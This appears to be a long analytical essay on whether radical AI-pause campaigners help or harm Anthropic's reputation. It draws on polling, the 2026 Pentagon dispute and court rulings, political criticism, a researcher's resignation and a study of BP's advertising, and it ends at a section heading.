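WGCU's "around $1.5 trillion" is therefore the value at the offer price with the promised shares included. Anews gives $1.4 trillion at the same price, which fits neither column and probably reflects another way of counting shares. Whether Anthropic raised a record amount also depends on which shares are counted. Its $81.3 billion beat the $75 billion that the rocket and AI company SpaceX raised in June, but not the $86.25 billion SpaceX reached once its banks had sold extra shares. Anthropic's total could still reach $93.5 billion if its banks do the same.

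The offering shows that investors expect Anthropic to make a lot of money, but it is a poor measure of reputation. Prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered their estimates after a briefing on its finances, then lowered them again, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Opinions of Anthropic's caution can hardly have changed that much in five weeks. Index funds, which buy automatically, may also take up to 30 per cent of the shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

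### Did anything change after a protest?

Rejectionists held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in September 2025 and a march in March 2026. If radical opposition raises the company's standing, some measure of that standing might have risen after one of these protests.

About two months after the hunger strike, the Washington Post's pollster found Anthropic doing about as well as the fictional company. The strike had therefore not made Anthropic noticeably popular, although a small gain can't be ruled out without an earlier poll. In late January 2026, Claude was still outside the hundred most downloaded iPhone apps in the United States.

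The best evidence for an effect is that Anthropic made the Harris ranking at all. The Harris Poll began by asking 6,226 Americans which companies were on their minds. It asked them between 15 and 22 December 2025, after the hunger strike and before Anthropic's public break with the Pentagon. But Anthropic had released a much better version of its programming tool three weeks earlier, and that got far more attention than the strike.

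The effect of the march is harder to isolate, because the Pentagon dispute dominated news about Anthropic that month. YouGov has tracked opinion daily since mid-January but has published only the comparison between February and July. People's preference for Claude rose 0.8 points between those months, which includes any effect of the march, most of the reaction to the dispute and every new product in that period. The march is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect on AI users, unless something else lowered their preference for Claude.

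These polls can't detect small effects. Suppose 5 per cent of the public hears about a march, and hearing about it improves their opinion of Anthropic by 0.14 standard deviations, the gain from radical tactics in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. The average for the whole public would rise by 0.007 standard deviations. A pollster would need to question more than 300,000 people before the march and as many afterwards to have a good chance of detecting that rise. The polls therefore can't rule out such an effect, but it would be too small to explain how a company that few Americans had heard of became known to about half of them.

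Rejectionists might have more influence on legislators, their staff and AI researchers, who are more likely to know both the campaigners and the company. None of these polls covered those groups separately.

### Programming tools and business sales

Anthropic upgraded Claude Code, its programming assistant, on 24 November 2025. Experienced programmers found that they could give it instructions, walk away and come back to nearly finished software. The Washington Post reports that some of them called the following holidays "Claude Christmas". In early February, a 150-word post about a feature for automating legal work set off a fall of about $250 billion in companies' market value, apparently because investors feared that Claude would replace those companies' products. These events made Anthropic famous among programmers and investors before most people had heard of its quarrel with the government.

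Anthropic had also focused on business customers early, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes much of its lead over OpenAI and xAI to that focus. Customers who pay by usage accounted for $24.2 billion of the growth in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions for $6.5 billion. So nearly four-fifths of the growth came from heavy users such as software companies. A firm that spends millions on an AI model may well prefer a supplier with a reputation for safety, but it is unlikely to choose one because protesters made it look moderate.

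Anthropic's sales also seem to have depended on the quality of the models. Sales growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz attributes mainly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. He expected growth to recover because Anthropic had since released a better model.

YouGov's figures also suggest that Anthropic isn't growing mainly because of a flattering public image. Among people who know each brand, Claude makes a worse general impression than ChatGPT but scores higher on customer satisfaction, at 62.5 compared with 55.0.

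### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the American government's classified networks, and it held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under special terms for government, according to an Anthropic court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In September the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

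In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to comply. Amodei refused, arguing that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Military Times' *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) also quotes Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies automation. She said Amodei "caused this mess" because Anthropic had spent years exaggerating what such systems could do.

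On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. His formal decision of 3 March led the department to order Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and to bar contractors from using them in their work for the department (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026).

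Hegseth had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

- **California.** In late March a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily stopped the administration from enforcing its wider ban. On 27 August she struck down one of the two designations. The statute behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that it didn't cover a company enforcing the terms of its contract in good faith. She also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.
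- **Washington.** In April an appeals court declined to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. This statute refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term and not for its views.

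Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress meant the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not yet announced a decision.

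Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon work, including work contractors do for the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that, after the first rulings, Anthropic could still sell to other agencies, and contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government's actions could cost it revenue and cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the passage from a version Reuters saw before the prospectus was published.

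### How the public reacted

At first, the dispute brought Anthropic many customers. On 28 February Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). By 5 March more than a million people were signing up each day. One app store reviewer wrote, "You prioritize ethics over government cash and I applaud you for that."

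Many people were reacting to OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon, agreed within about a day of the ban. In *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) connects Claude's rise with the spreading calls for a boycott. The research firm Sensor Tower found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent. ChatGPT may still have had more new users than Claude. Similarweb, another research firm, estimated that on 1 March ChatGPT had 312,210 US downloads and Claude had 185,510.

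Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in online sentiment grew mainly because OpenAI's score fell. The analytics firm Pulsar scored how positively people wrote about each company online between 20 February and 4 March. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's fall accounts for about 70 per cent of the 8.9-point increase in the gap.

A boycott of OpenAI called QuitGPT may also have begun earlier. *When the Government Banned Claude and the Internet Rallied Behind It* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm PushLeads and so a weak source, dates it to early February and traces it to a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president. Claude had already spent most of that month among the 20 most downloaded iPhone apps, so the Pentagon can't be the only reason for its rise.

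Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Forty-seven per cent sided with Anthropic and 31 per cent with Hegseth. The company had the support of 78 per cent of Democrats, 60 per cent of independents and 14 per cent of Republicans. The pollsters described the dispute before asking about it, so many respondents may have had no opinion of Anthropic until then.

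### Why this is not a radical flank effect

People were comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and the Pentagon, which both wanted fewer restrictions than it did, rather than with anyone who wanted more. The reviewer who applauded the company for putting ethics before government money was praising it for being strict. The comparison would have been the same without any rejectionists.

The theory arguably fits OpenAI better. The Pentagon saw Anthropic as the supplier with the unreasonable demand, and the president called it radical. OpenAI then won the contract, perhaps partly because it looked easier to deal with, although it was an obvious alternative anyway.

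The boycott of OpenAI resembles the private politics game, in which a confrontational group can help the self-regulating firm by attacking its competitor. But the boycotters objected to a donation and a military contract, and many of them recommended Claude instead, which someone who opposes all frontier AI development would be unlikely to do.

Rejectionists could have contributed indirectly, for example if their criticism had made Anthropic's staff less willing to compromise with the Pentagon. Anthropic would then have benefited from the pressure Jo Freeman described rather than from looking good by comparison. The polls and the reported court rulings don't show whether this happened.

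### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that different people will change their minds at different times.

| Explanation | Whose opinion of Anthropic should improve most | When |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with radicals | People who have just heard of the campaigners | After protests |
| Product quality | People who use Claude | After better models |
| Business sales | People whose employers buy Claude | After their employer signs up |
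| Boycotts of OpenAI | People who leave ChatGPT | After controversies at OpenAI |
| Pentagon dispute | Democrats and independents who followed it | After 27 February 2026 |

A pollster could test these predictions by surveying the same people before and after a protest announced in advance, as Social Change Lab did for the M25 blockade. The survey would ask whether they had heard of PauseAI, Stop AI and an invented group, included to show how many people claim to recognize names they don't know. It would also ask whether they use Claude and how far they trust Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to limit themselves. If protests made every AI company less popular but hurt Anthropic least, Anthropic's standing relative to the others would improve even though its own score had fallen, so the pollster would need to report each company's score as well as the gaps between them.

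People who follow AI news are more likely to hear of both the campaigners and the company, so awareness of the two could be correlated even without a flank effect. Researchers could address this by showing real coverage of a protest to a random half of the participants and questioning everyone again a month later. To study the effect on recruitment, Anthropic could ask new employees and people who turned down its offers what they had thought of its critics.

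The easiest test would use data YouGov already has, comparing its daily figures for the weeks just before and just after the March 2026 march. However, it would need about 9,000 AI users in each period to have a good chance of detecting a one-point change in preference for Claude.

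## When does radical opposition damage the cautious developer?

The polls that couldn't detect a small gain in Anthropic's standing after a protest couldn't have detected a small loss either. A loss is just as plausible in theory, because people who see everyone who warns of an AI catastrophe as an alarmist will give Anthropic little credit for being more polite than the rest.

### One camp of alarmists

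David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's "AI czar" in 2025 and later co-chaired President Trump's council of science advisers. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that he saw Anthropic as one of the "AI doomers" using regulation to slow progress, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*. A year later, he blamed calls for an AI slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). By then, those calling for a slowdown included both campaigners for a moratorium and Anthropic's chief executive.

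Some of Sacks's supporters have tried to show that the camp has common funders. The partisan blogger amuse, in *Follow the Power*, points out that Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In 2025, a fund associated with Tallinn recommended grants of $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, both of which work on the dangers of AI. The blogger concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's posts.

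Organisations that share a funder don't necessarily share a policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of danger was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. But a reader who accepts the blogger's account will see Kokotajlo as Anthropic's partner, so his criticism won't make the company look moderate.

Being grouped with the company may hurt the campaigners more than it hurts the company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) summarises Sacks's core claim as the view that the whole conversation about AI safety is one company's commercial tactic. If Sacks is right, PauseAI's volunteers are helping to market a company they want to stop.

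### Fear-mongering and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep competitors out. For more than a year, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking it.

He first criticized Anthropic's tone, saying on a podcast in May 2025 that the company had a pattern of making "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". He called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but saw no evidence for that level of alarm and suspected an agenda. Freedom Bunker's partisan article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his remarks and presents them as prophetic.

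In October 2025 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears. 404 Media quotes him describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

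Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a later statement quoted by Market Briefs, Amodei promised useful products, honesty about risks and benefits, and cooperation with anyone serious about getting AI right.

Anthropic stayed active in politics. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Gold (2026) reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that a rival group opposed to state AI laws had received more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president and several of the company's top investors.

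In August 2026 Sacks attacked a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. He attributed the plan to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said the self-regulation was a "fig leaf" for a government agency that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture".

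Other politicians joined in that autumn. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary" (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

The charge of regulatory capture is partly reasonable, because testing before release would probably take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the leading companies are building a "moat" and "using the safety as the reason".

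But Anthropic's record on legislation doesn't fit Sacks's version well. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that the company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and then endorsed SB 53, a far weaker bill. If Anthropic had wanted the heaviest possible rules, it would have had reason to support SB 1047. Its record better fits Lansing's suspicion that it wants rules that suit it, or the more ordinary explanation that it thought SB 1047 was a bad bill.

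Critics who worry about AI risk made a complaint like Lansing's in October 2026, after the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, called the bill similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. Anthropic was therefore under attack both for wanting too much regulation and for wanting too little. Its position, roughly in the middle, did not make it popular with either side.

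### Did the campaigners cause the hostility?

These attacks count as a negative radical flank effect only if the radicals contributed to them. Sacks mostly objected to what Anthropic's own people said and did: Amodei's warning about white-collar jobs, Clark's essay and the company's lobbying. According to the Journal, he also took Anthropic's hiring of three Biden administration officials as a sign that it would oppose his agenda. Amodei had called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election. Sacks would have had these complaints even if PauseAI and Stop AI had never existed.

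Anthropic describes the danger in a similar way. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company warns in its prospectus that the political environment, its engagement with policymakers and its positions on AI regulation and safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Its advocacy and its executives' statements have already drawn criticism from unnamed "influential political figures". The company says it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It still expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

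In the quoted passages, the blame falls on Anthropic's own positions, and protesters aren't mentioned. Campaigners could still have made matters worse by leading officials to treat any warning about AI as doomerism. Amodei believes something like this happened in 2023 and 2024, but nobody has measured it.

Keeping its distance from radical opponents did not protect Anthropic either. In January 2026, Amodei told readers to avoid doomerism. According to Gupta's account of flank effects, a clear signal like this should protect a moderate. Yet by September, Sacks was describing the fears that Amodei had helped to raise as a panic. The signal may never have reached people in Washington, or Amodei may have cancelled it when he called for slower development that month.

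Some of the anger was about disclosure, not anyone's views on catastrophe. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites, and one official told Curi that the company was "hiding the ball". Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews.

### A critic from inside

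On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, and called for a pause. He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little or no human work.

His post got more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that anger over data centres had made people more receptive, and notes that a warning can spread simply because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true.

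Evan Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Rejectionists had made the same points for years, but a company can dismiss outsiders as ill-informed more easily than it can dismiss the head of its own alignment team. A Bloomberg Opinion column published by Mint used Coxon's and Hubinger's posts to argue that Anthropic's position makes no sense, because its leaders should not be racing to build superintelligence if they believe it could kill everyone.

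Anthropic had answered in June that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". The column asks why an explosion in AI's abilities would be any safer if it started at Anthropic. It says that the company doesn't seem to have many more safety staff than its competitors, and that it had recently refused to let a British AI security agency test its latest model. The column concludes that, by Anthropic's logic, perhaps nothing can make the company stop.

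If a more reckless company would build the same system just as soon, Anthropic may be right that a careful company's withdrawal could increase the danger. But outsiders can't check whether a rival would do so, and the argument justifies continuing however dangerous the technology becomes. Amodei partly addressed these problems on 12 September, when he called for frontier companies in democratic countries to slow down together and promised that independent evaluators would work permanently at Anthropic's offices (Kahn 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

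Sacks pointed to the same contradiction when he told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity". Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* quotes him saying that Amodei should explain how to make AI safe or let someone else lead the company. A rejectionist would agree with everything except letting someone else lead it. The charge is more dangerous to Anthropic than guilt by association because it can persuade both people who fear AI and people who think the fears are exaggerated.

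It is unclear how much the episode hurt the company. According to the Associated Press, the AI companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to highlight their safety work and present themselves as cautious market leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in October that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Three weeks later, investors bought the shares at a price above the planned range. The contradiction may matter more to Anthropic's researchers and the people it hopes to hire, who have less reason than shareholders to overlook it.

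Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The blogger amuse supports him by noting that The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted. The timing suggests that somebody briefed the newspaper in advance, as people who want publicity often do, but it is not evidence that Anthropic arranged an attack on itself weeks before it sold shares. Anyone who believes that it did will see even a protest resignation as part of the company's campaign, and is unlikely to see rejectionists as separate from Anthropic, however fiercely they attack it.

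### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Critics on the left have also questioned Anthropic's motives. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (May 2026) calls Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" a pitch deck as well as a warning. It argues that investors who believe AI is the most consequential technology in history, and Anthropic its responsible developer, should want Anthropic's shares. It notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after the essay appeared. It also calls Amodei's proposals, such as transparency laws and research into how models work, too modest for someone who thinks AI could soon destabilise civilisation.

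The timing is weak evidence, since investors had probably begun negotiating a deal of that size before they could read the essay. The article argues that companies in a race can't stop without falling behind, even if everyone in them understands the danger. It stops short of calling the warnings insincere.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes three arguments against such theories. First, experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Second, the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risks from superintelligence,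 and in 2017 he worried on a podcast about an arms race between AI developers. Third, these schemes would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots.

This is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says. His warnings could still bring in money, because a sincere warning can impress an investor too. The New Republic's headline requires only that they bring in money, but its suggestion that Amodei's modest proposals cast doubt on his beliefs requires more.

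Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, argues that if a company used fear as marketing, it would want its staff to spread that fear. He says that AI companies, especially Anthropic, instead discourage current employees from discussing their views on extinction, mainly through cultural pressure. Hubinger and Benton spoke anyway, so the discouragement evidently doesn't stop everyone.

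The sales-pitch charge concerns Anthropic's own warnings, but it is easily confused with the argument about radical campaigners because in both a company profits from talk of catastrophe. An investor who hears from Amodei that AI will soon outthink everyone may buy shares without knowing PauseAI exists. If every campaign group closed, Anthropic's warnings could sell Claude just as well, but the company could no longer look moderate by comparison.

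The theory that fear sells also implies that Anthropic should sound alarming, while the contrast theory implies that it should sound calmer than its critics. Mowshowitz found that in the prospectus, where a sales pitch matters most, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. That tone fits the contrast theory better, although lawyers would have advised it too.

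### Blocked projects and threats of violence

Opponents can damage a developer without changing anyone's opinion of it. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count by the research group Data Center Watch that Lichtenberg cites. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists community opposition to data centres as a risk. But many of those opponents worry about electricity bills rather than extinction, and they also make computing power scarcer for Anthropic's competitors.

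Violence would be more likely to affect reputations. OpenAI's lockdown in November 2025 followed an alleged threat rather than an attack. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Quick condemnation helps outsiders tell peaceful campaigners from a violent individual, but it may not help a company that makes similar predictions about AI.

In experiments using fictional campaigns, violence by one group slightly helped a peaceful group in the same movement. But politicians can use violence to discredit a whole movement, as they did after the arson attacks on abortion clinics. If someone attacked an AI company and cited Hubinger's estimate as the reason, opponents of regulation could blame Anthropic for spreading the fear. If Anthropic were the target, it might gain sympathy, but for being a victim rather than for being moderate.

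### Who is judging?

Whether radical opposition hurts Anthropic's reputation with someone probably depends on whether that person fears AI and whether they can tell the company apart from the campaigners.

| | Sees separate groups | Sees one camp |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares the fear** | Anthropic looks like a practical ally or a hypocrite | Anthropic looks like one of many credible voices |
| **Doubts the danger** | Anthropic looks reasonable by comparison | Anthropic looks like another alarmist |

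Sacks and Moreno are close to the bottom right, where association with radicals does the most harm. They also show why an audience's power matters more than its size. An administration that treats all warnings as part of the same panic can withhold contracts and visas, and favorable app reviews would not make up for that, however many there were.

Most voters are not in that group. In polling by David Shor, which Mowshowitz quotes, 64 per cent considered it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. People who believe this have less reason to think badly of a company for warning them. However, AI ranked 22nd out of 39 issues by importance, so many voters may never look closely enough to tell Anthropic apart from its critics or its competitors.

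A legislator who begins to fear AI may go straight to a radical critic instead of the moderate company. Nate Soares of MIRI, which wants an international halt, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six members of Congress came by with questions such as "How much time do we have?"

People who share the radicals' fear of AI and know the groups well, such as many of Anthropic's own researchers, already know that Anthropic is not PauseAI. But the radicals could still turn them against the company by persuading them that a developer this worried about AI should stop developing it. Each new employee who says so in public makes that argument harder to dismiss as the view of outsiders.

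## Does a reputation for caution free a developer or bind it?

Suppose that Anthropic does look better beside its radical critics, and that legislators, customers and recruits come to trust it more. The argument still requires that this trust make the company harder to constrain, but it could also make the company easier to constrain. A legislator who trusts Anthropic might drop her plan for compulsory licences, or she might expect the company to keep all its promises to her and turn against it if it doesn't.

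### What a good reputation can buy

Officials have limited time and may spend less of it on a company they trust. Voluntary oversight can also reduce their scrutiny if it persuades them that someone is already watching. AI companies are pitching outside evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A government that accepts this argument has less reason to write a law. But Anthropic is unlikely to have received much leniency from the Trump administration, which shut it out of Pentagon work.

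A trusted company may also shape the law. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its RSP, says that the principles behind such policies helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI. These governments have begun to require frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic first published one in 2023, so it probably had less to change than a company starting from nothing. A developer that must publish a framework can't quietly abandon it, but may still have a lot of freedom to decide what goes in it.

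Rules written around a company's existing practice would look like this, but so might sensible lawmaking, since legislators often copy what a company has already shown to be feasible. Anthropic suggests in the policy that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A company trying to keep competitors out would have little reason to say this, although it is easy to say.

Reputation may matter most in hiring. Remmelt Ellen, a critic from within the AI safety community, argues that Anthropic's founders acted as "moderate accelerationists", people who sped up AI development and gave flawed safety reasons for it. His case starts at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020, he and several other future founders of Anthropic published "scaling laws", which relate a language model's performance to its size, its training data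 and the computing power used to train it. Ellen thinks this drew competitors' attention to the benefits of scaling up. The group then left to start a competitor. Prominent people in AI safety recommended that engineers apply there, and wealthy allies invested.

One reason given at the time for building larger models was that somebody else would soon build them anyway. Ellen replies that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but did not invest heavily in scaling them up until ChatGPT appeared. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. Another reason was that whoever built the models first would have time to make them safe. Ellen says the safety work that followed was fairly superficial, and that other companies would have done much of it anyway because customers and regulators would have demanded it.

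Ellen says his account isn't balanced, and nobody can check his guess about the lost years. Much of what he describes happened before Anthropic existed, so the company's reputation can't have caused it. The part about recruitment is more relevant. Another critic claims that dozens of people who work on making Anthropic's models more capable would refuse to do the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If so, the company's reputation has attracted workers its competitors could not hire. Defenders reply that without Anthropic, the money and most of the researchers would have gone to companies that lobby harder against regulation. In that case, its reputation has affected where AI gets built more than how fast.

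### Forgiveness after an oil spill

A company with a good reputation may also face milder consequences when something goes wrong. The best evidence for this comes from petrol stations.

Between 2000 and 2008, the oil company BP ran an advertising campaign called "Beyond Petroleum". By 2008, a third of the people in one survey considered BP a green brand, and they ranked it the greenest of the major oil companies. In April 2010, a blowout sank its Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and about 206 million gallons of oil leaked into the sea. In *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014) asked whether American drivers punished BP for the spill, and whether they did so less where they had seen more of the campaign.

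Barrage and colleagues compared how prices changed during the spill at BP stations and at stations in areas with no BP station. They excluded other stations near a BP because those might have cut their prices too. Their main sample had 5,526 stations. In May 2010, the first month after the spill, prices at BP stations fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, or about 18 per cent of a typical station's margin. Over the five months until BP sealed the well, prices fell by an average of 1.1 cents, and sales to drivers who paid with a particular kind of company fuel card fell by 4.2 per cent. Prices recovered afterwards, but sales to those drivers stayed lower.

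The effect of advertising was harder to measure, because BP might have advertised most in places where people already liked it. Barrage and colleagues used elections to get around this problem. Political campaigns crowd out other advertisers, so cities that held more elections for mayor, governor and senator during those years saw less of BP's advertising, for reasons unrelated to local opinions of BP. Using only this variation, they estimated that an extra $3.6 million of advertising in a local media market reduced the fall in BP's prices by 1.44 cents a gallon, which is more than the average fall of 1.1 cents.

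The protection seems to have been greatest where people cared most about the environment, by measures such as how many drove hybrid cars. BP's share of petrol stations also fell by about 6 per cent in areas with little exposure to the campaign, but there was no detectable fall elsewhere. Barrage and colleagues consider this difference in station share only suggestive.

According to the BP study, the advertising may have led drivers to see the spill as bad luck, even though an official commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and its contractors. A company could therefore profit from looking green without becoming any safer. Critics of Anthropic fear something similar. The study's findings for green areas strengthen that concern, because the equivalent group in AI would be the people who worry most about catastrophe.

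The comparison has limits. It rests on one company after one disaster, and the advertising had no detectable effect on fuel card sales. Drivers' forgiveness also didn't protect BP in court, where it pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and agreed to pay $4 billion. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which would probably look into a serious failure more closely than a driver buying fuel would. It has also warned of accidents so often that it would struggle to call one bad luck, although some customers might credit its honesty.

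BP also didn't need radicals to gain this protection. Greenpeace and other groups had called the new branding greenwashing from the beginning, but the difference in prices came from BP's advertising, which varied between cities. If a company can buy forgiveness through advertising, contrast with its critics is at most one source of it.

### What a good reputation can cost

Public promises give critics something to quote. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, contrasts the company's later fundraising, its plans to sell shares and its warnings about the technology with its 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. One blog post does Anthropic little harm, but a senator or journalist can quote the same promise.

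A good reputation can also attract campaigners. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found, using boycott data, that companies became more vulnerable to activists when they tried to build a socially responsible image. They suggest that such an image raises expectations, which makes inconsistent behaviour more noticeable and more damaging. Unlike the players who went easy on the self-regulating firm in the privacy game, activists also want publicity for their cause, and a well-regarded target brings more of it.

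McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, argue that activists mostly choose companies that have been either very receptive to past challenges or very resistant, and tend to ignore those in between. They tested the idea with 15 years of data on 300 large firms. If they are right, Anthropic could face more pressure than a competitor that has been neither receptive nor resistant, and moderate groups seeking a specific safeguard might approach it first because it seems likely to agree.

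Attention from activists constrains a company only if somebody it depends on sides with them, and employees are the obvious candidates. Anthropic told investors that each employee supported more than $6.6 million of revenue in the year to September 2026, so it would lose a lot if a team of researchers left over a broken promise. Many of the researchers joined because of such promises. But the shares Anthropic gives its employees lose value if the company falls behind, and a researcher who resigns in protest gives up her influence over what the company builds.

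The staff have some formal power too, but they could use it to weaken the company's commitments as well as strengthen them. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its public mission, and the trust elects most of the board. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

### The promise to pause

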